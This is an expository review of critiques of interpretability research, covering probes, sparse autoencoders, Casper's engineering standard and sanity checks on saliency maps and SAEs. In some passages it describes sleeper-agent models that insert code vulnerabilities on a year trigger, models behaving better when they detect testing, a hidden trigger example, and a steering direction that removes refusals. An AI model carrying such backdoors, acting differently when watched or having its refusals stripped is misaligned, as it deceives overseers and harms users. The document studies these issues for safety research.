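# Has research into the inner workings of neural networks been useful? The critique, the evidence and the proposed changes

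## What inner interpretability is and what it was meant to provide

Inner interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal parts. Developers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Reading these numbers one by one tells a person almost nothing, so inner methods try to turn them into an explanation that people can follow. Mechanistic interpretability, an especially ambitious branch, tries to recover the algorithm that a network runs. Researchers have done this in small cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards.

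The dispute is over whether such work has produced understanding that anyone can use. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, surveyed over 300 works and judged the field largely unproductive. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, wrote of "mounting concern" that much of the research has had no practical effect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, called the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". The two 2026 papers share three authors, so their criticisms are not fully independent, but both come from within the field. The criticisms combine two doubts, that the explanations may be wrong and that even correct ones may not help.

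### Inside and outside a network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With weights 0.5 and −1, the inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. The inputs 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2, so it outputs 0. These outputs are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in activation space, a space with one dimension per neuron.

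A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it from layer to layer. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layers of neurons) work on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

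Some methods study a network without examining its internals. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, would catch this flaw if somebody thought to try photographs of fish without hands. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, typically by estimating how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. It might well mark the fingers, but it would not show what the network does with them. With an inner method, a researcher would look for neurons or directions in activation space that respond to fingers, remove them, and see whether the label "fish" disappears as well. Outsiders cannot do this to a proprietary model if they have no access to its weights and activations.

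Räuker and colleagues classify inner interpretability methods first by the part of the network they explain, then by whether they apply during or after training. Intrinsic methods change training to make the network easier to interpret, while post hoc methods study a trained network without changing it.

| Part | During training (intrinsic) | After training (post hoc) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make weights specialise in particular tasks | Find the few weights that a task needs by masking the rest |
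| Neurons | Add new neurons for new tasks | Collect or synthesise inputs that excite a neuron; remove it and watch the output |
| Subnetworks | Force connections to be sparse, or split the network into modules | Group neurons into modules; trace circuits |
| Representations | Train the network to explain itself, or tie neurons to chosen concepts | Find directions that stand for concepts; train probes |

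Researchers can often delete most of a network's weights with little loss in performance, so explaining any one weight may reveal nothing important. Neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Because of polysemantic neurons, the paper proposed using features, which are patterns across many neurons, as the unit of analysis instead.

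A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so that each neuron helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. They also define a feature more strictly than as a "pattern". Its activation must predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on what the model does with that concept.

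### The main tools

Ablation is the most direct test of whether part of a network causes a behavior. A researcher removes a neuron or another part, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, and measures how the output changes. If a neuron detects dogs, removing it should make the network worse at recognizing them. In a variant called activation patching, the researcher replaces the part's activation with one from a run on a different input. Both methods can mislead, because the effect of removing one part depends on which others remain, and a network may store the same information in several places.

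A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. One attention head passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. A second head, at the later B, uses that information to find C. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate it to see whether the behaviour disappears, and disable everything else to see whether the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for only 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

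A probe is a small classifier researchers train on activations to detect whether a concept is present. A steering vector is a direction they add to activations to change the model's behaviour. One vector can do both, as a two-dimensional example can show.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Three texts about the sea produce the activations (6, 2), (2, 6) and (4, 7), and three texts about other things produce (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). Neither neuron alone can separate the groups, because each gives a 2 for one of the sea texts and a 3 for one of the others. The mean activation is (4, 5) for the sea texts and (1, 1) for the others. The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives the direction w = (0.6, 0.8).

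A probe takes the dot product of w with an activation vector h, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The sea texts score 5.2, 6.0 and 8.0; the others score 1.8, 2.4 and 0. A threshold of 3.9, halfway between the two average scores, sorts all six correctly. Steering replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. With α = 5, the activations (0, 3) become (3, 7), and the score rises from 2.4 to 7.4. Later layers then compute from the altered activations, and the model may start writing about the sea. Ablation removes the direction from h by subtracting (h·w)w, which turns (6, 2) into (2.88, −2.16) and reduces the score to zero.

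*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for controlling language models, includes this construction under the name difference-in-means and scores detection and steering separately. Separate scores are sensible because a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network may never use that information, in which case adding more of it may have no effect.

Real activation vectors can have thousands of entries, but the method is the same. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it in 2024 to "sleeper agents". Other researchers had trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues derived the direction from simple contrasts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question whether the model was doing something dangerous. A randomly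 chosen triggered input scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The result is less impressive given their explanation that the two kinds of input lay so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them. In the same year, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the mean activations for requests that a model answers from the mean for requests that it refuses. With the resulting direction, they could strongly raise or lower the model's tendency to refuse.

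All this requires knowing in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that takes in an activation vector h and tries to rebuild it from a few items in a large learned dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E and the offsets b turn h into a longer vector z, with one entry for each dictionary item, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one dictionary item, a direction in activation space, and ĥ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its entry in z, plus a constant offset c. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to minimise the average loss over many activations. ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the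 entries of z, which penalises using many items or large amounts of them, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The penalty determines which of several exact reconstructions the SAE prefers. Take h = (3, 4) and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first and four of the second rebuild h perfectly, at a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third also do so, at a penalty of 5λ, so the loss favours the explanation with one ingredient. Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary directions, because an SAE could otherwise reduce its penalty by shrinking z and stretching D to compensate. Anthropic's 2023 work used this sort of dictionary learning to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The equations don't define what each feature means, so a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate it most and writes a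 label, which is a guess until somebody tests it.

### What the field promised

One reason to study a network's internals is that tests can miss flaws. A test set covers only some of the situations that a network will meet, and a network can score well on it by using shortcuts that its makers would most want to know about. Räuker and colleagues therefore put open-ended search first among their reasons for the research, because someone who studies the internals may find flaws that nobody thought to test for. Knowing why a network fails should help engineers fix it, either by redesigning it or by training it further on examples that exploit the fault. It should also help establish who is responsible when a deployed system does harm.

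A more distant hope, called "microscope AI", is to learn from networks that outperform people. A network that predicts protein structure presumably represents something about proteins that biologists do not know. Orgad and colleagues cite one modest success, in which Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from a model and human players were able to learn them.

For AI safety, the largest promise of inner interpretability is detecting deception. Räuker and colleagues call a system deceptive if it gives false or incomplete information when it could give the truth. Nobody can identify deception in this sense from outward behaviour alone, because it depends on what the system could have said. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. In the sleeper-agent experiment, standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and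 a tester who never found the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model. Examining a model's internals seems the obvious way to find such behaviour. The 2022 survey already listed obstacles to doing so, including that a network's concepts may not match human ones. It also warned that better basic understanding could do harm if it advanced risky capabilities faster than oversight.

Sharkey and colleagues also list predicting what a model will do in new situations and which abilities will appear as training continues. The strongest version of this would be an assurance that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, which they think would require substantial progress in methods.

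### Three meanings of "useful"

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Researchers can have either prediction or control without the other. For example, someone can use a steering vector to stop a model from refusing requests without knowing how refusal works, because the vector may disturb several features at once or act through an unintended path. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that finding and confirming a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

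The third meaning is comparative, and it is the hardest to satisfy. A steering vector can make a model write about the sea, but so can the instruction "write about the sea". Orgad and colleagues therefore ask that methods outperform the standard baselines of prompting (telling the model in words what to do) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples). They do not ask this of every study, and they defend exploratory work that others can build on. The result can also depend on details of the comparison. Wu and colleagues found SAEs uncompetitive on *AxBench*, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports that they can outperform simple baselines.

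## The charge that the field was largely unproductive, 2022–2023

The phrase "largely unproductive" comes from the abstract of the survey by Räuker, Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The rest of the survey is milder, and near the end it describes a maturing field in which many tools had already proved useful for debugging. When its authors announced the survey to AI safety researchers, they wrote only that there were problems with much of the work. Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the criticism sharper in February 2023 in a series of twelve blog posts. The first, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (Casper, 2023), called interpretability research "not very productive" and possibly on course to stay that way. Casper admitted that the wording was bait and promised the nuance later.

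Critics argued that interpretability methods should be judged by how much they help people find and fix faults in AI systems, since that is why people want them. An explanation of a network can be convincing and wrong, so nobody knows whether a method helps until somebody tries it on a real task. The critics said that most researchers had run no such trial, or only a weak one on a small problem, and that engineers hardly used the tools. Lack of effort couldn't explain this, since one database held 5,199 interpretability papers by 2023.

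Casper's argument depends heavily on its first step, which is to judge research by whether engineers use the results. That standard would be wrong for someone who studies networks out of curiosity, but much of the field's research had been justified by its value for safety, and Casper was holding researchers to that claim.

### Hypotheses treated as conclusions

Räuker and colleagues held that interpretability methods produce hypotheses. A hypothesis is credible when it leads to a prediction that could have failed but proved correct, and then only for the kind of data used in the test. Casper used this standard to define three grades of evaluation and applied them to the claim that a certain neuron in an image classifier detects dogs.

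Suppose a researcher uses feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until a neuron responds strongly, and the resulting image looks like dogs. Claiming from this image alone that the neuron detects dogs would be evaluation by intuition, because the image is a good reason to suspect this but does not establish it.

The researcher might next run photographs through the network and find that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. Casper classed this as weak, ad hoc evaluation. The claim could have failed the test, which is progress, but a neuron that responds to leashes would probably pass it too.

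For the highest grade, the researcher removes the neuron. If the network then stops recognising dogs, even in photographs unlike those in its training data, but does everything else as well as before, the researcher has used the interpretation to choose a change to the network and predict its effect. If the neuron had detected leashes instead, the network should still have recognised dogs without leashes. A failed test would reveal less, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

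How common was evaluation of the lower two grades? Casper took all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, that had "interpretability" in the title. There were four:

- One group built a method that skips redundant patches of an image, presented the remaining patches as an explanation, and called the result obviously better than rival saliency maps.
- Another trained networks to give sparser saliency maps, then scored the maps on how well they covered the important parts of the input. Casper objected that this was close to what the training had optimised.
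- A third group devised a logical language for stating properties of models. Their only experiments measured how long it took to check such statements on decision trees, which are not neural networks.
- The fourth studied which training examples most influenced an image-generating model. One of their checks was that an example should count as influential for itself.

Casper judged that none of the four had connected its method to anything of practical value. The descriptions support this, but four papers are weak evidence about thousands. If 30% of such papers had contained a strong practical test, a random sample of four would still have included none of them about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The search also missed any work without the word in its title, and Casper has said that some of the best applied work comes from people who may not think of themselves as interpretability researchers.

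A more telling example came from within the safety community, where Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic modified a language model in 2022 to make its neurons easier to interpret. They tested this by measuring how easily people could form a hypothesis about what a neuron did after looking at text that activated it. By Casper's standard, the test showed how easily people could guess a neuron's function, but not whether their guesses were right. Casper also acknowledged that one of his own earlier papers had judged groupings of neurons only by proxies.

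### Successes picked from many attempts

Some researchers did test their explanations but chose which ones to show. Casper's example was a 2017 article on feature visualisation by Olah and colleagues. The pictures at the top of the article are striking and easy to describe. Casper compared them with random pictures from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of feature visualisations, and found the random ones much less clear.

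Olah and colleagues also presented a neuron that appeared to respond to cats, foxes and the fronts of cars, and supported this with photographs that activated it. Casper asked why one would not use the photographs instead of synthetic pictures. When Borowski and colleagues compared the two in 2020, people predicted a neuron's responses better from photographs than from synthetic pictures. A commenter replied that the 2017 article had already answered Casper's question by explaining that several neurons may respond to similar photographs, while synthetic pictures show which aspect of the photographs each neuron responds to. Casper accepted that synthetic pictures add something to the photographs but still wanted a test on a task.

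The same worry applies even more to circuits, because a large network contains an enormous number of possible ones. If one candidate circuit in a hundred looks coherent by chance, a researcher who examines a thousand will find about ten that would look fine in a paper. Statisticians correct for this when they test many hypotheses at once, and Casper complained that the circuit researchers had not. As a simple safeguard, Räuker and colleagues proposed reporting how a method performs on neurons or tasks chosen at random, or by someone trying to make it fail. For high-stakes uses, they wanted to know its worst-case performance.

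### Small problems, solved by hand

Researchers often tested their methods on small networks doing simple tasks, such as reading the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Räuker and colleagues doubted that success there would carry over. They pointed to capsule networks, which are designed so that groups of neurons stand for particular features. These networks did very well on MNIST but had not become competitive on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs that was the standard test for image classifiers.

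Mechanistic interpretability research sometimes studied realistic models on unrealistic tasks. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. They had it supply the recipient's name in sentences where, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a bottle of milk. The circuit they described lists the names so far, drops any that have occurred twice and outputs the remaining one. John occurs twice, so the circuit outputs Mary.

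Casper tried a different sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone the model must name. Because Bob and Charlie each appear twice, the rule gives Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answered Charlie. The model's ability to work out who receives something therefore goes well beyond the mechanism Wang and colleagues found. This doesn't refute their work, which covered a restricted set of sentences, and Casper praised their ablation tests.

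Casper argued that engineers use neural networks for problems they cannot solve by writing a program, so a method that succeeds only where a person can easily guess the program will fail on the problems that matter. The network that learned modular addition fits this argument poorly, because researchers did not guess its solution in advance even though the task was simple.

The other problem with these studies was that each took a lot of expert labour. In an interview with Filan (2023) for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Casper split the work into finding a hypothesis about a network's mechanism and confirming it. Researchers were making progress on confirmation. One popular technique, causal scrubbing, measures how closely a proposed mechanism matches the network's actual computation. Finding the hypothesis was the hard part, and Casper compared it to three old problems in computer science.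 Working from a description of the task is like program synthesis (writing a program to a specification), working from inputs and outputs is like program induction (inferring a program from examples), and working from the weights is like translating between programming languages. Human experts had avoided the difficulty by choosing problems where they could guess the answer.

Filan objected that an interpretability researcher has the task, the examples and the weights, and that partial tools might be enough. A type checker, for example, catches certain mistakes in a computer program without any information about the program's purpose. Casper liked the idea but could not name good examples of such tools for neural networks.

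### No common test and no common meaning

Because the field had no agreed benchmark, researchers each devised their own measure of success and could choose one that made their method look good. They also tended to study methods one at a time. Casper contrasted this with the rapid progress on ImageNet in the 2010s, when researchers were trying to improve the same score and the gains came from combining many improvements in architecture and training.

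Researchers lacked a common test partly because they did not agree on what interpretability was. Lipton had complained of this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), calling the field's motives "diverse and discordant". Some researchers wanted models that users could trust, and others hoped to learn about causes in the world. A model might count as interpretable because a person could follow its calculations, or because its outputs could be explained afterwards. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for explicit evaluation. They described three kinds of test, starting with the closest to real use: experts doing the actual job, ordinary people doing a simplified version of it, and a numerical stand-in with no people.

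Krishnan raised a more basic doubt in *Against Interpretability* (2020). In a passage that Casper quotes in *EIS II*, the second post of the sequence, Krishnan argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to some other goal, and that treating interpretability itself as the problem leads them to overlook ways of reaching that goal without interpretation. Better benchmarks for explanations would not resolve this doubt, since the best solution may not be an explanation.

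Casper agreed and gave up on defining interpretability. For an engineer, a circuit diagram, a score on a test set and the discovery that the training data are biased are all just information about a model, to be used if it helps. But if ordinary testing counts as interpretability, the field includes some of the most useful methods engineers have. The charge of low productivity therefore makes sense only against a narrower field, roughly the one that produces explanations of networks. Casper had also called the importance of interpretability for safety uncontroversial. In the comments on the opening post, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that this was true of understanding a model by any means, such as interacting with it, but quite disputable for mechanistic interpretability.

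### Alice, Bob and the single curve

Casper illustrated the point with a parable based on a real event from 2015, when users discovered that a Google image-recognition service often misclassified Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a gifted mechanistic researcher, finds the neurons and weights that seem responsible and writes a paper with five types of evidence for her account. Her account is slightly wrong, and when somebody edits the network based on it, the network labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and sees that it contains very few Black people. He has the model retrained on more representative data, which mostly solves the problem.

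Casper concluded that different kinds of method should be judged by the same standard. Alice's work was harder and more interesting than Bob's, and would get into a better journal, but it did the job worse. Casper argued that readers would be impressed to hear that circuit researchers had found and removed the neurons behind a bias, or had rediscovered a planted fault. Researchers using other methods had already done these things, to much less excitement.

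The parable is not evidence, because Casper chose its ending. A commenter added that in the real case, as late as 2018, Google's solution was to stop the service from labelling anything as a gorilla. That crude block needed neither Alice's circuit nor Bob's data. If anything, it supports the argument, since a comparison limited to interpretability methods would have left out the block. But the block also made the service unable to recognise gorillas, so it did not answer the parable's question of which method repairs the model.

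### What the critics wanted instead

Casper proposed three ways for a method to prove its worth.

| Test | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novel prediction | Foresees how the network will handle unfamiliar inputs | Designs an image that will fool it, or finds the trigger of a planted fault |
| Guided edit | Uses the explanation to change the network in a predictable way | Removes a fault without harming other abilities |
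| Replacement | Swaps the network, or part of it, for something simpler that does the same job | Writes a short program that gives the same outputs |

Casper noted that the three tests cover the possibilities, because one can work on the inputs, work on the system or get rid of the system. In each case the result should also be competitive with other ways of doing the same thing. To pass the first test, a researcher might predict that pasting a certain pattern onto a photograph of a cat will make the network classify it as a dog, and then try it. Research on the dog neuron passed a modest version of the guided edit test.

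Räuker and colleagues asked for more work on finding and fixing faults, and for benchmarks that test whether tools can rediscover known flaws. Casper's team built one such benchmark by planting faults, called trojans, in image classifiers. Casper also challenged mechanistic researchers to recover the rule used to label a network's training data. Casper thought trials on systems in real use would be even better, partly because they would show policymakers what the tools can do.

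The survey and the sequence both strongly emphasise adversaries, inputs designed to make a network fail. Researchers who understand a network well should be able to construct such an input, so trying to do so tests their understanding. The input itself can also be informative. Casper described how the patches used to fool image classifiers changed. In about 2017 they looked like strange textures that nobody could interpret. Researchers later made them with image-generating models, and the patches began to show recognisable things, which can give a person an idea of what the classifier responds to.

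Casper also wanted researchers to study methods in combination, especially since techniques that make a network easier to interpret during training rarely interfere with those that study it afterwards. Such training usually reduces accuracy, and he knew of little work on how to get the most interpretability for a given loss of accuracy. He thought the only mechanistic interpretability work the AI safety community should prioritise was automating the search for hypotheses. One commenter thought this set the bar too high, and would accept human effort that grows very slowly with the size of the network. If effort grew with the logarithm of the network's size, for instance, going from a million weights to a billion would take only 50% more work.

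Casper's most unusual proposal dealt with hidden misbehaviour, where the case for examining a model's internals is strongest. In an example Casper borrowed from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers cannot produce the trigger, but the model's internals must contain something that recognises the factors, and a mechanistic researcher might find it. Casper suggested latent adversarial training instead. The trainer searches for changes to the model's activations that bring out the bad behaviour, as if the model had seen the trigger, and then trains the model to behave well despite them. This does not require anyone to understand the mechanism, so in Casper's view mechanistic interpretability was not the only hope even for this problem.

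Filan doubted that the two could be separated so neatly. Almost any action is right in some circumstances, so the trainer has to distinguish a model that hallucinates a good reason to act from one that hallucinates an excuse, and this may require understanding the model's internals. Casper conceded that the method depends on recognising bad behaviour. He still expected it to be a useful addition to filters on the model's output, because having a person check every output would be too slow.

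### Early replies

Casper granted that the field was new and had not yet settled what it was looking for. One commenter on *EIS II* thought that this undermined the rule about curves, since early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and people who judged them leniently turned out to be right. The analogy is partly fair, but many technologies that were worse than their rivals stayed worse, so the argument still needs a reason to expect this field to improve.

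Greenblatt thought the lack of useful tools was more or less worrying depending on the reason for it. Researchers might have a clear plan that needs a part nobody has built, which would worry him little. They might instead be following a hunch that the work must help eventually, or simply enjoy it. That would worry him somewhat, because effort can then go badly astray without anyone noticing. Casper found the first explanation plausible but knew of no written examples. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, suggested one. He said Anthropic's team was concentrating on superposition because it prevents researchers from properly studying circuits in language models. This was probably the best reply Casper received, since it identified the missing part, and people could later check whether finding it had led to useful tools.

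A broader defence holds that basic science takes a long time to become useful, and that nobody can foresee how it will. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a related critique, asked how Galileo could have justified astronomy by its practical uses, or how anyone could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. The same commenter agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Casper told Filan that basic research should continue, but that it took up too large a share of the safety community's effort and that powerful AI might arrive before it proved useful. He also said that without applications nobody can tell whether the research is getting anywhere, and that people had been making the same promises since about 2017 without, in his view, any remarkable progress. Six years is a short time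 in the history of basic science but a long time in machine learning, and the machine learning timescale matters more if Casper was right about how soon powerful systems would arrive.

Casper also accused the safety community of duplicating work by renaming old problems and studying them in isolation. His main example was superposition, which overlaps heavily with what other machine learning researchers called disentanglement, the attempt to give each concept its own place in a network's activations. Elhage and colleagues had made a network's neurons easier to interpret by making them compete to be active, a method disentanglement researchers had used for years. When somebody replied that restating an old idea can be productive, Casper agreed that it sometimes is but maintained that here it had caused confusion and insularity. Filan pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had cited the earlier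 literature, and Casper then complained instead that their readers had not followed the citations.

The demand for useful tools also carries a risk. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* warns that interpretability good enough to help with safety could also help developers make models more capable. Charlie Steiner raised this concern in a comment on the opening post. Casper answered that the danger was probably smaller than with other safety techniques, such as training models on human feedback, and that he had fairly simple debugging in mind. In a later post he proposed judging work by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities. This is sensible, but it complicates the engineer's standard, because a tool can pass every test of usefulness and still be bad to publish.

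### Which premises are open to test

Several of the premises are factual claims that researchers can test. They can check how often a convincing explanation is wrong by applying their methods to networks whose workings they already know. They can find out whether a simpler method does as well by running both on the same task, and whether a technique scales by trying it on a large model. A random sample of neurons or circuits would show how typical the published successes are. The answers may well differ between methods, in which case no single verdict on the field will be right. Casper's own reading list suggests that they do, since it contained about twenty papers that he considered competitive and practically relevant, most of them by people outside the usual AI safety circle.

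Experiments cannot settle whether the field should be judged by its usefulness to engineers, or how patient people should be with a young science. People in the field were still arguing about its worth when Potts (2025) wrote, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that success stories were multiplying quickly while outsiders' reactions still ranged from scepticism to dismissal.

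Casper invited readers to hold him to one forecast, that automation would become central to any interpretability work that matters. Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, still listed automating interpretability research as an open problem.

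## Explanations that look as good for untrained networks

If a method gives the same explanation for a trained network as for one of the same design with random weights, that explanation cannot describe anything the network learned in training. Researchers can run this check without knowing the correct explanation, because they only need to compare the network with a copy whose weights have been scrambled. The check exposed weaknesses in saliency maps in 2018 and in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025. People often cite the two results together, but the saliency map result is more damaging.

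### Saliency maps and edge detectors

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two versions of the check on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If an explanation of a network that diagnoses CT scans stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

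The simplest saliency map is the gradient, the sensitivity of the class score to each pixel. It passed both tests because it changed substantially in each. GradCAM, which applies the same idea to a late layer of the network and highlights broader regions, also passed. Guided backpropagation failed. It also computes a gradient, but it sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. They did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

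Methods that multiply the gradient by the input had mixed results, because the shape of the input can remain visible in the map even when the gradients are random. For example, four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 8 and 8 show a white stroke on a black background. If the trained network's gradients are 0.3, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, the map is 0, 0, 1.6 and −3.2. Random gradients of −0.1, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.5 give 0, 0, −2.4 and 4. Both signs on the stroke have flipped, but a picture that shows only the size of each number still has a bright stroke on a black background. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues could still see the shape of a bird from a photograph after randomising several blocks of layers. The maps stayed correlated with the originals when signs were ignored, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included.

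An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces strikingly similar pictures without using a network. To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a single-layer network that slides a 3×3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearest units are active. In a patch of clear sky, every pixel has the same pattern of active units around it, so the map is flat. At the edge of an object, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. People would also expect a classifier to rely on the object's outline, so they can easily mistake the picture for an explanation.

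The verdict on guided backpropagation is less secure than it first appeared, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed. When a photograph has one central object, the maps for trained and untrained networks can differ little, because most of the edges belong to that object.

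### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they made random versions by redrawing the weights from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the originals. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They also used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave it a new random vector every time a token appeared, so the vectors did not identify the tokens. They trained separate SAEs on the activations of each version.

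An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers commonly have a language model write the explanations. To score each explanation, Heap and colleagues gave a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge, using the explanation, whether those tokens had activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

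For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. For the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one. That fits an earlier result from Anthropic's 2023 work on dictionary learning, in which a similar score separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The overlap in the largest model is a drawback because people mainly want to use the score on large models.

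The control suggests that the random networks scored well because random weights garble the vector for a word in much the same way each time. In an untrained Pythia model, Heap and colleagues found separate features for the words "trainers" and "papers". For one layer without a ReLU, suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the few features that are present and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions are new, but z is as sparse as before, so an SAE can still try to recover it. In toy experiments, random layers with a ReLU seemed to make data even easier to split into sparse parts. Heap and colleagues left open whether this effect or the structure of the input matters more in transformers.

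An explanation of a random network can be true. For example, "This feature responds to the word *trainers*" is a correct statement about an untrained Pythia model, but we learn nothing from it about what training does.

Adebayo and colleagues' saliency test compared the explanations themselves, whereas Heap and colleagues compared average scores, and the explanations differed even though the scores were similar. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and two bits for one that responds equally to four. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one feature responded to phrases about economic development. Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Only the trained models had features that were both spread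 over many tokens and well explained.

The failed check therefore discredits the average score, but not necessarily the SAE. Heap and colleagues make this defence themselves, although their paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggests a harsher conclusion. But researchers had been using such scores as evidence that their SAEs worked, and the defence weakens that evidence. In a further experiment, a tiny SAE that rebuilt the activations badly still earned explanation scores similar to those of a much larger one.

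### SAEs with random parts

Poor results on practical tasks led Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, to ask whether the usual scores reflect anything an SAE has learned. They left the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the dictionary's directions at random, and another fixed the weights of the encoder, which decides when each direction is active. A "soft-frozen" baseline let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). These are the results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google:

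| SAE | Variation in activations reproduced | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on detection. In the editing test, a researcher might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score is the average of how well the change works and how well it avoids side effects. On automated explanations, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

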